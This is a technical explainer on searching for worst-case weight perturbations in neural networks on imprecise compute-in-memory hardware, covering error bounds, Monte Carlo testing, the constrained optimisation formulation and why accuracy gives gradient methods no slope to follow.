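# Searching for worst-case weight perturbations: the constrained optimisation problem and its relaxation for gradient methods

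## Small weight errors and their worst combination

A neural network's output depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which are chosen during training. A weight perturbation is a set of changes added to the weights afterwards, one per weight. The worst-case weight perturbation is the one that reduces the network's accuracy the most while changing no single weight by more than a stated amount. It matters to engineers who run networks on imprecise hardware because it determines how badly a chip can perform when all its parts are within specification. A modern network has millions of weights, too many to try every combination of changes, so researchers look for the worst one with the same gradient-based tools that train networks.

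### The vocabulary of the problem

Most of the work described here concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The input passes through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight, adding up the products, and applying a simple non-linear function to this weighted sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. During training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) point out in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* that softmax does not change the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

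Suppose an image shows a handwritten 7, the logit for "7" is 12, and the runner-up is "1" with 9. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest of the others, here 3. A positive margin means a correct answer, and accuracy is the share of a dataset on which the margin is positive. Training lowers a loss, a smooth measure of how far the outputs are from the right ones, rather than optimising accuracy directly. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes when each weight moves a little and the others stay fixed. Training takes small steps against the gradient to lower the loss, while a search for damaging weight changes takes small steps along it to raise the loss.

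In optimisation, the objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise. Here the objective is accuracy, and the aim is to minimise it. A constraint is a condition that any answer must meet; here, no weight may move by more than ε, the perturbation bound. The feasible set contains every perturbation that meets the constraint. With two weights it is a square with sides of length 2ε, with three it is a cube, and with n it is an n-dimensional box with 2ⁿ corners.

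### Where weight errors come from

The problem in this form grew out of work on compute-in-memory hardware. A conventional processor spends much of its time and energy moving weights from memory to the arithmetic units, whereas compute-in-memory chips do the multiplication where the weights are stored. A grid of memory cells, called a crossbar, holds the weights as electrical conductances. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire, so the column produces a weighted sum in one step. Programming a cell rarely gives it exactly the intended conductance. The usual remedy, called write-verify, is to program the cell, read it, send a correcting pulse if it is too far from the target, and repeat until it is within tolerance. One cell holds only a few bits, so a weight may need several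 cells. In the set-up of *Special Session* (2025), for example, an 8-bit weight occupies four 2-bit cells, whose errors are multiplied by 1, 4, 16 and 64 in the final value. The bound for the whole weight is the sum of the cells' largest permitted errors, each multiplied by the cell's place value. *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) uses a bound of 0.03, so each weight may be anywhere within 0.03 of its intended value.

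That bound simplifies how the hardware behaves. Write-verify deals with programming errors, which may be the dominant source of error during inference, according to *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021). But conductance can keep changing after a cell has passed its check, so *A Fully Digital Relaxation-Aware Analog Programming Technique for HfOx RRAM Arrays* (2023) remeasures its test chip 1,000 seconds after programming. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, also include read noise and slow drift. Many studies instead model the error as a bell curve centred on zero, which has no upper limit; *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses one whose width depends on the weight. A hard limit of 0.03 is therefore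 a modelling choice, and a reasonable one for the moment of programming.

Weight errors also affect language models on analogue memory. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) attributes these errors to device variability, drift and finite programming precision. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) studies Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, in some configurations with as few as 20 distinct conductance states per device.

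Rounding errors occur on ordinary hardware too. To save memory and power, practitioners store weights with fewer bits, which moves every weight to a point on a coarse grid. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) treats the result as a perturbation with two possible values per weight, one for rounding up and one for rounding down. Hardware faults also change weights. Memory cells wear out and stick at one value, after about 10⁷ writes for resistive memory, according to Yan and colleagues' reliability chapter. *Unicorn-CIM* (2025), on the vulnerability of high-precision compute-in-memory, cites earlier work on single-event upsets, in which a particle strike flips a stored bit. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose, and the survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) cites several such attacks. One flipped bit can move a weight by much more than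 0.03, so a small per-weight bound suits programming and rounding errors better than it suits faults.

### Random draws and the worst permitted error

The standard test of a network against such errors is Monte Carlo testing. The engineer starts from a statistical model of the errors, draws one at random for every weight, adds them to the network, measures accuracy on a dataset, and repeats the exercise until the distribution of accuracies settles down. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) describes a plain version of the procedure, with errors drawn uniformly between −a and a. Accuracy fell to nearly random levels once the noise was much larger than the typical spread of the weights themselves. (In networks whose weights the researchers then reduced to their signs, a moderate amount of noise actually helped.)

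*Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives around 300 as the usual number of draws, although the 2022 paper on safety-critical systems mentions up to 10,000. Three hundred draws are enough to estimate average accuracy, even for a network with millions of weights, because the precision of the average depends on the number of draws and how much accuracy varies between them, not on the number of weights. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the mean of 300 draws is typically off by about 0.3 points.

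The same draws also give percentiles. In the 2023 paper, Yan and colleagues propose reporting the k-th percentile of accuracy, which is the value below which k per cent of the results fall. With 300 draws and k = 1, that is the third-lowest result.

Finding the lowest accuracy anywhere in the feasible set is a different problem. It involves only the bound on the weight errors, not their probabilities, and random sampling is a very poor way to solve it.

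### An example with 10,000 weights

Take a single logit that sums 10,000 weights on inputs of size 1:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i, \qquad x_i = \pm 1$$

Each weight may move by up to 0.03 in either direction.

Suppose the errors are independent and uniform between −0.03 and 0.03. Each error has a standard deviation of 0.03/√3, about 0.017. Variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √10,000 = 100 times larger, or about 1.7. Now suppose every error has the maximum size, 0.03, and the opposite sign to its input. Each product drops by 0.03 and nothing cancels, so the logit falls by 10,000 × 0.03 = 300.

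If the example has a margin of 20 and only the true class's logit moves, random errors would have to produce a shift of more than eleven standard deviations to change the prediction, whereas coordinated errors need only 0.002 per weight, a fifteenth of what the bound allows.

The gap between worst-case and random errors widens with the number of weights, n. Independent errors mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as √n, while coordinated errors add up in proportion to n. The ratio between the largest possible shift and the standard deviation of a random one is √(3n), which is about 17 for 100 weights, 173 for 10,000 and 1,700 for a million. A tolerance that looks strict for each device can therefore be quite loose for a large network as a whole.

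Drawing more random samples barely helps to find the worst case. In this example, the largest drop in the logit would typically be about 5 among 300 draws and about 7.5 among 100,000. The chance that a single draw lowers the logit by 30, a tenth of the maximum, is below 10⁻⁶⁵. At almost every point in the box, the effects of the individual weight errors largely cancel, and the most harmful corner is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The average over random draws can therefore converge even though no draw comes close to the worst case. Yan and colleagues report such a gap between 100,000 random draws and a directed search.

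*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made this argument about inputs before it was applied to weights. Tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in a weighted sum, while random noise with an average of zero has no expected effect on that sum. The argument carries over to weights because a weighted sum treats weights and inputs alike. In the paper's experiments, a network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of the images that the researchers had altered in the worst direction they could compute. As a control, training on images with random pixel noise left that figure at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, whereas training on the worst-direction images reduced it to 17.9%. Two later papers analyse the contrast more rigorously, again for inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that a linear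 classifier in 2,500 dimensions tolerates at least 15 times more random noise than worst-case noise. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the analysis to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too sharply curved.

### From one sum to a real network

The example overstates the worst case in one respect, because its errors are chosen to suit one input. A real network's accuracy is measured over a whole dataset, and a different image has a different pattern of signs, for which the same errors may cancel or even help. However, a real network also has several layers, and errors in an early layer affect every layer after it, which can make the damage worse. Simple arithmetic is not enough to determine whether one small perturbation can ruin accuracy on most of a dataset at once.

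The reliability chapter by Yan and colleagues describes an experiment on random weight errors in LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. The experimenters took one image, drew 10,000 sets of random errors and recorded how each output changed. The changes followed a bell curve, as they do in the toy sum, and the pattern held across seven combinations of network and dataset, including one network with 110 layers. The support is only empirical, and 10,000 draws are too few to show much about the far tail, but nothing in the results suggests that random errors often line up by accident.

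Rounding provides the clearest case of coordinated weight errors. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, rounded only the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to 4 bits. Rounding every weight to the nearest grid point gave 52.29% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs. A hundred random choices of up or down averaged 52.06%, with a standard deviation of 5.52 points and a best result of 63.06%. Rounding every weight up or every weight down gave 0.10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among a thousand classes.

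All of these roundings are in the same feasible set, because each weight moves to one of its two neighbouring grid points. Yet the uniform choices are more than nine standard deviations below the random average, and finding them required no search. A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so an offset shared by all the weights of a filter accumulates across a patch of the image. Because a four-bit grid is coarse, the individual errors are not small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that coordination makes errors more harmful than that errors within a bound like 0.03 are dangerous.

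### Choosing between the two questions

Whether to measure typical or worst-case performance depends on what produces the errors and how serious a single failure would be. For a phone chip whose cells err independently, the average and a low percentile describe the performance customers will get, and Monte Carlo testing measures both. If an attacker chooses the errors, their probability under random noise is irrelevant, and only the worst permitted case matters.

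Yan and colleagues argued in 2022 that in safety-critical hardware, such as medical devices, flight control or nuclear systems, the worst case matters however unlikely it is. In 2023 the same three researchers, with two co-authors, put the probability of the worst case occurring naturally below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They said it could safely be ignored in common natural environments and called worst-case analysis impractical for judging these accelerators. This is their argument for the percentile as a middle course. Qin and colleagues, from the same group, now use the worst-case search to show how far accuracy can fall and the percentile as the target for engineering.

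For independent errors, the later position seems right, and the toy example supports it. But this conclusion depends heavily on independence, which the 2022 paper assumes as a proof of concept while noting that fabrication defects have both local and global correlations. A defect that pushes thousands of cells in the same direction is much more likely than thousands of independent errors that happen to do so, though it would rarely match the exact pattern that does the most harm.

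A percentile is also only as accurate as the error model used to compute it. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2021), in *Edge AI without Compromise*, compared simulation with measurements on their own chip and found a difference of 2.32 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, when the simulation included only two of the seven imperfections they list. A worst-case figure does not depend on the distribution of errors, but it is valid only if the errors stay within the assumed bound, and a cell that relaxes after its last check can exceed that bound.

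## Writing the search as a constrained optimisation problem

In their 2022 paper on safety-critical systems, Yan and colleagues turned the question of the worst permitted error into a formula. Yan, Hu and Shi (2023), in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, repeat it in a longer version of the work, and Qin and colleagues restate it in March 2026. In slightly tidied notation it reads:

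$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \bigl|\{(x,t)\in D : f(W+\Delta W,\,x)=t\}\bigr| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\Delta W_i| \le th_g$$

Here f is the network's architecture, the fixed sequence of layers and functions, and W is its set of trained weights. D is a dataset of inputs x paired with their correct labels t. The function f returns logits rather than a class, so "f = t" is shorthand for "the class with the highest logit is t". The expression in braces is the set of examples that the perturbed network still classifies correctly, and the bars around it denote the size of that set. In the constraint, the bars mean absolute value, and th_g is the perturbation bound, the ε of the earlier example. Since f, W and D are fixed, the search can change only ΔW. The trained weights in these experiments lie on a 4-bit or 8-bit grid, but ΔW is continuous because an analogue cell can take any value within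 its tolerance.

Suppose the network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 images correctly. The objective equals 9,900 when ΔW is zero, and the goal of the search is to make it as small as possible. ΔW = 0 is always permitted, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. The count must be a whole number between 0 and 10,000, so some perturbation in the box must attain the lowest value. Changing the weights slightly usually leaves all 10,000 predictions unchanged, so a whole region of the box usually gives this same lowest count. "The worst-case weight perturbation" means any perturbation in that region.

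The formula also relies on two assumptions about the hardware, which Yan and colleagues state. The first is that the error is added to the weight and does not depend on the weight's value. *U-SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2024), a later paper on programming these chips, allows that the error can depend on the target value, in which case each weight would need its own limit. The second is that the errors are independent. In the optimisation problem, this means that no weight's error restricts any other's, so the feasible set is a complete box, including the corners where every weight errs in the most harmful direction. If the physics of the chip ruled out some combinations of errors, the feasible set would be smaller and the worst case might be milder.

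### Which weights may move

The formula above allows every weight the same amount of movement. On a crossbar chip, these are the weights held in the memory cells. Separate digital circuits carry out steps such as pooling and the non-linear functions, and the formula treats these steps as exact.

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version in which each layer has its own bound, and analyses errors in one layer, a chosen group of layers, and all layers. It proves that an error in the last layer can change the difference between two classes' logits by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. With 10,000 inputs of size 1 and a bound of 0.03, that is 600. The earlier example gave 300 because only the true class's logit could change, whereas here the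 rival's logit can also rise. For an error in an earlier layer, the limit also includes factors for the size of the weights in the layers after it, which can increase or reduce the error's effect on the output.

Freezing some layers only removes perturbations from the feasible set, so the worst case over the whole network is at least as bad as the worst case over any one layer. A search confined to one layer that reveals no weakness therefore cannot rule out weaknesses in other layers, though any weakness it does reveal is also a weakness of the whole network.

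On some chips, not every weight has a bound. Because write-verify is slow, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *SWIM*, propose verifying only the weights whose errors would do the most damage. Their method ranks the weights by an estimate of how much an error in each would raise the loss, verifies them in batches of 5%, and stops once accuracy is close enough to the original. This makes programming up to ten times faster. But in their model, the error of an unverified cell follows a bell curve with no upper limit. The worst-case problem is meaningless for such a chip, since an unverified weight could take any value. An analyst would have to cut the bell curve off somewhere, perhaps at three standard deviations, and the answer would depend on the cut-off. Qin and colleagues present worst-case analysis and selective verification as complementary. They may be in engineering practice, but the worst-case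 constraint assumes that every cell is checked, and selective verification deliberately leaves some unchecked.

### Which examples count, and whether they share a perturbation

Worst-case accuracy depends on the network, the bound and the dataset D. A search fits ΔW to the images in D much as training fits W to the training images, so the perturbed network may do worse on D than on new images, which are mostly what a deployed chip processes. To account for this, one can search on one set of images and measure accuracy on another, although the formula has only one D and does not require a second set.

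A small dataset makes the worst case look worse, because a single perturbation has to cause errors on fewer images, and the weight changes that cause those errors can conflict. For example, take a classifier with weights (1, 0) that answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its two inputs is positive. The correct answer is "yes" for both (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each has a sum of 1. Suppose each weight can move by up to 0.6. Adding (−0.6, −0.6) to the weights lowers the first sum to −0.2, and adding (−0.6, +0.6) does the same to the second. No single perturbation can make both examples fail, because that would require lowering the first weight by at least 1. The worst accuracy is therefore 50% under one shared perturbation and 0% if each example has its own.

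This holds generally. Write cᵢ(ΔW) = 1 if the perturbed network classifies example i correctly, and 0 if it does not. Then, for n examples,

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(\Delta W)\ \ \ge\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\Delta W}\ c_i(\Delta W)$$

The left side is the problem of Yan and colleagues. The right side corresponds to the definition that Tsai and colleagues use in their theory, where an input counts as a failure if any permitted perturbation makes the network misclassify it, and the perturbation may differ between inputs. This definition makes proofs easier because each example can be handled alone, and it is conservative because the accuracy it gives is never higher than the accuracy under the worst shared perturbation. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) draws a similar contrast between altered weights and altered inputs.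 It calls the worst case for weights "global" because a change to the weights affects every example at once, and the worst case for inputs "local" because an attacker can tailor the change to each image.

The shared version is the right one for programming errors, because a chip keeps the same errors from one image to the next until someone reprograms it. Read noise, however, varies each time the chip reads a cell, so in principle the chip could process each image under its own worst combination of noise values, and the right side of the inequality would be the relevant one.

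### Fixing the bound or fixing the failure

The formula gives the greatest damage possible within a fixed bound. We can instead fix the damage, say at an accuracy of 10% or less, and look for the smallest bound that makes it possible. Both problems concern the same curve, A(ε), which is the lowest accuracy attainable within a bound of ε. A larger bound permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so A(ε) can only fall or stay level as ε grows. The first problem is to find A(ε) for a given ε, and the second is to find the smallest ε for which A(ε) is at or below the target accuracy.

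An engineer who already knows the tolerance of the cells needs the first reading, while one who is still deciding how much time to spend on write-verify needs the second. Yan and colleagues use the second reading for LeNet, the digit classifier. They find that the bound must be tightened to 0.009, less than a third of their usual 0.03, for LeNet to lose no more than about 5 percentage points of accuracy in the worst case their search can find.

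The two versions of the problem are easy to confuse. Yan and colleagues compare their search with an existing gradient-based attack called weight PGD, which they describe as looking for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The procedure that Tsai and colleagues publish under that name instead fixes ε and takes repeated steps that raise the loss, clipping every weight back to within ε of its starting value after each step. It does not look for a small perturbation. The 2022 experiments used a slightly modified version of the attack, and the comparison is fair only if that version could use the full 0.03, because a method that stops at the first success may never reach that limit.

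### The shape of the feasible set

Researchers also bound the perturbation in several different ways, and the same figure can mean very different things in each. The table applies four kinds of limit to the earlier example, a logit that sums 10,000 weights on inputs of +1 or −1. (The numbers are illustrative and come from no paper.)

| Feasible set | What it permits here | Largest drop in the logit |
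|---|---|---|
| Per-weight box | Each weight moves by up to 0.03 | 300 |
| Euclidean ball | The square root of the summed squared changes is at most 0.03 | 3 |
| Box over physical parameters | Ten parameters, each shifting its own group of 1,000 weights by a common amount of up to 0.03 | About 7.6 if the inputs' signs are random; 300 if the signs are all the same |
| Limit relative to the layer | The Euclidean length of the change is at most 1% of the length of the weights, whose typical size is 0.1 | 10 |

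Although the box and the ball both use a limit of 0.03, the box permits up to a hundred times as much damage. The ball lets a single weight move by 0.03 if the others stay fixed, but only by 0.0003 if all 10,000 move equally. A ball large enough to contain the box would need a radius of 3, which would let a single weight move by a hundred times its tolerance of 0.03. The worst perturbations also differ. For a single weighted sum, the worst one in the box moves every weight by the full 0.03, however small its input, while the worst one in the ball moves each weight in proportion to its input.

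Write-verify checks each cell separately and does not limit the total error, so the box describes it better. Other hardware needs a different feasible set, such as a finite list of altered weights when stored bits can flip.

The third row suits errors with a common cause. A change in temperature or supply voltage may shift thousands of weights together, so the search runs over a few physical parameters rather than the weights. One study of optical hardware has only 32 of these parameters. Ten parameters give a box with 1,024 corners, few enough to test them all, although in a network with several layers the worst point need not be a corner. How much milder the worst case becomes depends on the signs of the inputs. If they are mixed, the common shift mostly cancels within each group. But inputs from a layer that replaces negative values with zero all have the same sign, so nothing cancels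 and the parameters can do as much harm as 10,000 free weights.

### Rescaling and relative limits

The last kind of limit comes from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, which uses worst-case weight changes during training to make networks more resistant to altered images. For each layer l, with weights w_l and perturbation v_l, it requires

$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

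where the double bars denote the size of the whole set of numbers and γ is a small constant. The paper gives two reasons. Weights in different layers have different typical sizes, so one fixed limit cannot suit them all. And the size of a layer's weights is partly arbitrary, because of a property of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero.

Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's output. The original and rescaled networks compute the same function, but the same absolute error in their weights affects them differently.

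Suppose a network has one weight u, a ReLU, and a second weight v, with an input of 1. If u = 1 and v = 1, the output is 1. Lowering both weights by 0.03 gives 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, a loss of 6%. If u = 10 and v = 0.1, the output is still 1, but lowering both weights by 0.03 gives 9.97 × 0.07, or about 0.70, a loss of 30%. With u = 100 and v = 0.01, the same reduction makes v negative, and the output falls to about −2. Under a relative limit that lets each weight fall by 3% of its own value, the output falls to about 0.94 in all three cases.

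So a bound of 0.03 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of a network's weights, and comparing two networks under the same absolute bound may partly compare the scales of their weights. A limit relative to each layer's size corrects for rescaling whole layers, but not for rescaling a single unit, where multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones changes the proportions within a layer. The 2020 paper does use a finer normalisation, filter by filter, for the random directions along which it plots changes in the loss.

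Making each weight's limit proportional to that weight would be wrong for memory cells, where the error does not shrink along with the weight. It would also hold small weights almost still, even though they can matter. In the *U-SWIM* experiments on LeNet, the size of a weight correlated less strongly with the accuracy lost when it changed (0.45) than a measure based on the curvature of the loss did (0.83).

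### From a cell's tolerance to a weight's bound

For compute-in-memory chips, the bound follows from the way the cells store a weight. Yan and colleagues consider a weight of M bits in cells of K bits each, so the weight needs M/K cells. Cell i should hold the value gᵢ, a whole number between 0 and 2ᴷ − 1. After write-verify it holds gᵢ + nᵢ, where the error nᵢ lies between −th and th, and th is the tolerance at which programming stops. Each cell's value counts 2ᴷ times as much as that of the cell below it, so the stored weight is

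$$W_p=\sum_{i=0}^{M/K-1} 2^{iK}(g_i+n_i)=W_{des}+\sum_{i=0}^{M/K-1}2^{iK}n_i$$

where W_des is the intended weight. Setting every nᵢ to th gives the bound

$$th_g = th\sum_{i=0}^{M/K-1}2^{iK}$$

For an 8-bit weight in four 2-bit cells, the place values given earlier add up to 85, so th_g is 85 times th. The top cell contributes 64 of the 85, about three quarters of the bound. Since each cell's error can vary independently within its tolerance, the weight can take any value between the two extremes.

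These figures are in the weight's integer units, where an 8-bit weight runs from 0 to 255. With th = 0.06, the bound is 5.1 for an 8-bit weight and 0.3 for a 4-bit one. The 2022 paper nevertheless uses 0.03 for both its 4-bit and 8-bit networks, which makes sense only as a fraction of full scale, the largest value the weight can represent. In *U-SWIM*, Yan and colleagues similarly measure a device's error relative to its highest possible conductance rather than its current one.

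The paper does not write out the division by full scale, so the arithmetic that follows is not its own. The place values form a geometric series with the sum (2ᴹ − 1)/(2ᴷ − 1), and full scale is 2ᴹ − 1. Hence

$$\frac{th_g}{2^M-1}=\frac{th}{2^K-1}$$

A weight's relative tolerance does not depend on the number of bits in the weight. It is the same as the relative tolerance of each of the weight's cells, which have a full scale of 2ᴷ − 1.

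With 2-bit cells, the divisor is 3, so a tolerance of 0.06 gives a bound of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.1 gives 0.033. The 2022 paper describes programming each weight until the difference is "below 0.1, i.e., th = 0.06", and reports a bound of 0.03. After rounding, that bound agrees with a tolerance of 0.1 but not with 0.06. The 2023 version repeats all three numbers.

The 0.06 probably comes from *SWIM*, which the 2022 paper cites for it. In *SWIM*, Yan and colleagues program each weight until the difference is below 0.06, but they store 4 bits in each cell rather than 2. The divisor is then 15, and the tolerance would give a bound of only 0.004. The group's papers also cite earlier work in which write-verify kept weights within 3% of their ideal values, so 0.03 seems reasonable as a round figure for what the procedure achieves, though it does not follow from th = 0.06.

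If 0.06 were the true tolerance of 2-bit cells, the published searches would have allowed each weight 1.5 times the error that the hardware permits. The real worst-case accuracy could then be higher than the true minimum for 0.03. The searches would still be valid for the bound they used.

The choice of full scale also determines how the rescaling problem affects a real chip. If the designer maps the largest weight in each layer to full scale, multiplying a layer by 10 also multiplies its permitted error by 10, so the two versions of the network are equally robust. This no longer holds if all layers share one scale. In simulation too, a change of ±0.03 equals 3% of full scale only if full scale stands for a weight of 1. In a layer where full scale stands for 0.3, the same change is 10% of full scale.

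## Why accuracy gives a gradient method nothing to follow

The constraint in that formula is easy to handle, since it only keeps each weight inside an interval. The trouble comes from the objective. Write mᵢ(ΔW) for the margin of example i once the perturbation is in place. For n examples, accuracy is

$$A(\Delta W)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[m_i(\Delta W)>0\bigr]$$

where the indicator **1**[·] is the earlier cᵢ, equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Margins vary continuously with the weights. If no margin is exactly zero, a small enough change in the weights leaves every margin on the same side of zero, and accuracy stays exactly where it was. Its slope is therefore zero in every direction. Accuracy changes only where a margin crosses zero, and there it jumps, so it has no slope at all. Apart from degenerate cases, the points where this happens form thin surfaces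 that take up none of the box's volume. A search that steps along the gradient almost always stays put.

### One weight and three examples

Suppose only one weight can change, by an amount δ between −0.03 and 0.03, and images A, B and C have margins 0.1 + 5δ, 0.05 − 5δ and 0.125 − 5δ.

| Change in the weight | A | B | C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 to −0.02 | wrong | right | right | 2/3 |
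| between −0.02 and 0.01 | right | right | right | 3/3 |
| 0.01 to just under 0.025 | right | wrong | right | 2/3 |
| 0.025 to 0.03 | right | wrong | wrong | 1/3 |

The search starts at δ = 0, where accuracy is flat, so neither the accuracy there nor its values nearby indicate that the worst case is at the right-hand end. A search that happens to move left finds one error and then another flat stretch. The margins, however, have slopes of 5, −5 and −5 at δ = 0, so raising δ brings both B and C closer to failure. Accuracy discards this information, which is why practitioners optimise a smoother function of the outputs instead.

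With 10,000 images the jumps are smaller and far more numerous, but the function is still flat between them. A gradient measures the slope at a single point, so it is zero there, even though the staircase may look like a slope from a distance.

Yan and colleagues call the problem extremely difficult to solve directly because its objective is non-differentiable. The objective is non-differentiable at its jumps, but its flat stretches are a greater obstacle to a gradient method. He and Little (2023) point out in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that the gradients of the 0–1 loss, which is the number of misclassified examples, are zero everywhere they exist. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, present a solver for constrained deep-learning problems that requires only functions with continuous derivatives almost everywhere. Accuracy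 meets that condition as worded. But the solver stops at a stationary point, roughly one where the gradients indicate no improvement in any direction, and with accuracy as the objective the starting point would already be stationary.

### Difficulties that gradients can cope with

Three other features make the problem hard, but none of them leaves a gradient method without a direction.

The margin is not a convex function of the weights. In the earlier network with two weights u and v, the output is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1), and a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest point, but without convexity a gradient search may settle on a perturbation that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the box. Because that perturbation is still in the box, the accuracy measured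 under it is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy.

Networks also have kinks. ReLU has one at zero, and the margin has another wherever two rival classes tie for the highest logit. The slope is undefined at a kink, as it is at a jump in accuracy, but there is usually a slope to follow on either side of a kink. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient steps on ReLU networks with up to 1,000 inputs, eight hidden layers and 10,000 neurons per layer, holding the weights fixed and searching for the input that gives the highest output. Such a network is piecewise linear in its input, with kinks only where the pieces meet. Another method, which solved each piece exactly before moving to the next, did best on the shallowest and narrowest networks, but the gradient steps needed less computation and overtook it as the networks grew. Local optima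 did form along the kinks, and restarting from a slightly disturbed copy of the best point helped the search escape them. The experiment is only indirect evidence about weight perturbations, because the networks had random weights and the search moved inputs, but ordinary training constantly moves weights across the same kinks.

The large number of weights is a serious obstacle only for search methods that work without a gradient. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, finds the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Yan and colleagues therefore estimate that their search needs about as much time and memory as training.

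### Searching with the count alone

The simplest of these is random sampling. On LeNet, 100,000 draws took Yan and colleagues 15 hours, and the lowest accuracy among them was 97.34%. Their gradient search, which used a surrogate, brought accuracy down to 7.35% in five and a half minutes. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet, random sampling took 231,000 minutes, or about 160 days, while the gradient search took two days.

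Evolutionary search makes better use of each evaluation. It keeps a population of perturbations, measures the accuracy under each, discards the least harmful, and produces new candidates by altering or combining the rest. However, it can choose between candidates only if their accuracies differ. For the earlier logit with 10,000 weights and a single example with a margin of 20, moving every weight by the full 0.03 in a random direction typically shifts the logit by about 3, and the chance that it falls by 20 is roughly one in 10¹¹. Until that happens, all candidates score the same and selection is no better than chance. A large dataset helps, because some images have margins close to zero and are misclassified early. Each generation still needs one evaluation per candidate, so on a large network the method is probably more useful for checking a gradient result than for replacing the gradient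 search.

One could also estimate the gradient by finite differences, by changing one weight slightly, measuring accuracy again, dividing the change in accuracy by the change in the weight, and repeating this for every weight. Yan and colleagues' timings imply 0.54 seconds per evaluation for LeNet. With roughly 60,000 weights, a single gradient would take nine hours, and their search used 500 steps. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with 11.7 million weights and 139 seconds per evaluation, one gradient would take about 51 years.

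Most of the slope estimates would be zero, since changing one weight rarely alters any prediction. In the three-image example, a step of 0.005 to either side leaves accuracy unchanged, while a step of 0.015 to the right is long enough to detect B's failure. Longer steps cross more jumps but give a poorer estimate of the slope near the starting point. Moving all the weights together in a random direction takes only two evaluations, but gives the slope only in that direction.

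### Counting errors is hard even for a linear classifier

An exact method can use the flatness, because each flat region corresponds to one pattern of right and wrong answers and a finite dataset allows only finitely many patterns. He and Little study the two-class linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a line with two inputs and a plane with three. They prove that, for N examples with D inputs in general position, checking the boundaries that pass through D of the examples is enough to find the lowest possible number of errors. For 150 examples with three inputs there are 551,300 such boundaries, and He and Little give a worst-case running time of 1.2 seconds. For the same task, they give a time of nearly 317 years for an earlier branch-and-bound algorithm, which repeatedly splits the problem and discards parts that cannot contain the best answer. *Optimal-margin evolutionary classifier*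 (2018) also rejects branch and bound as impractical for real-world classification because its running time is exponential.

On six small datasets, He and Little's exact solutions were 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate on the training data than the best of three standard approximate methods, so a surrogate can miss the optimum even in a tiny problem. But the exact method's running time grows as Nᴰ⁺¹ for N examples and D inputs, and none of the datasets had more than six inputs. With 10,000 examples and 84 inputs, the number that LeNet's last layer usually receives, the method would have to check more than 10²⁰⁰ boundaries.

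There are theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone will find a fast exact method. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, consider labelled examples whose features are all 0 or 1. A halfspace is a two-class linear classifier. A monomial is a rule such as "feature 2 is on and feature 5 is off", and every monomial can be written as a halfspace. The paper proves that, for any constant ε > 0 (not the perturbation bound here), it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction ½ + ε of the examples correctly, even when some monomial labels a fraction 1 − ε correctly. With ε = 0.01, this means that even when a linear classifier with 99% accuracy exists, no fast algorithm can be relied on to find one with 51%, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. Always giving the more common label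 is enough to reach 50%.

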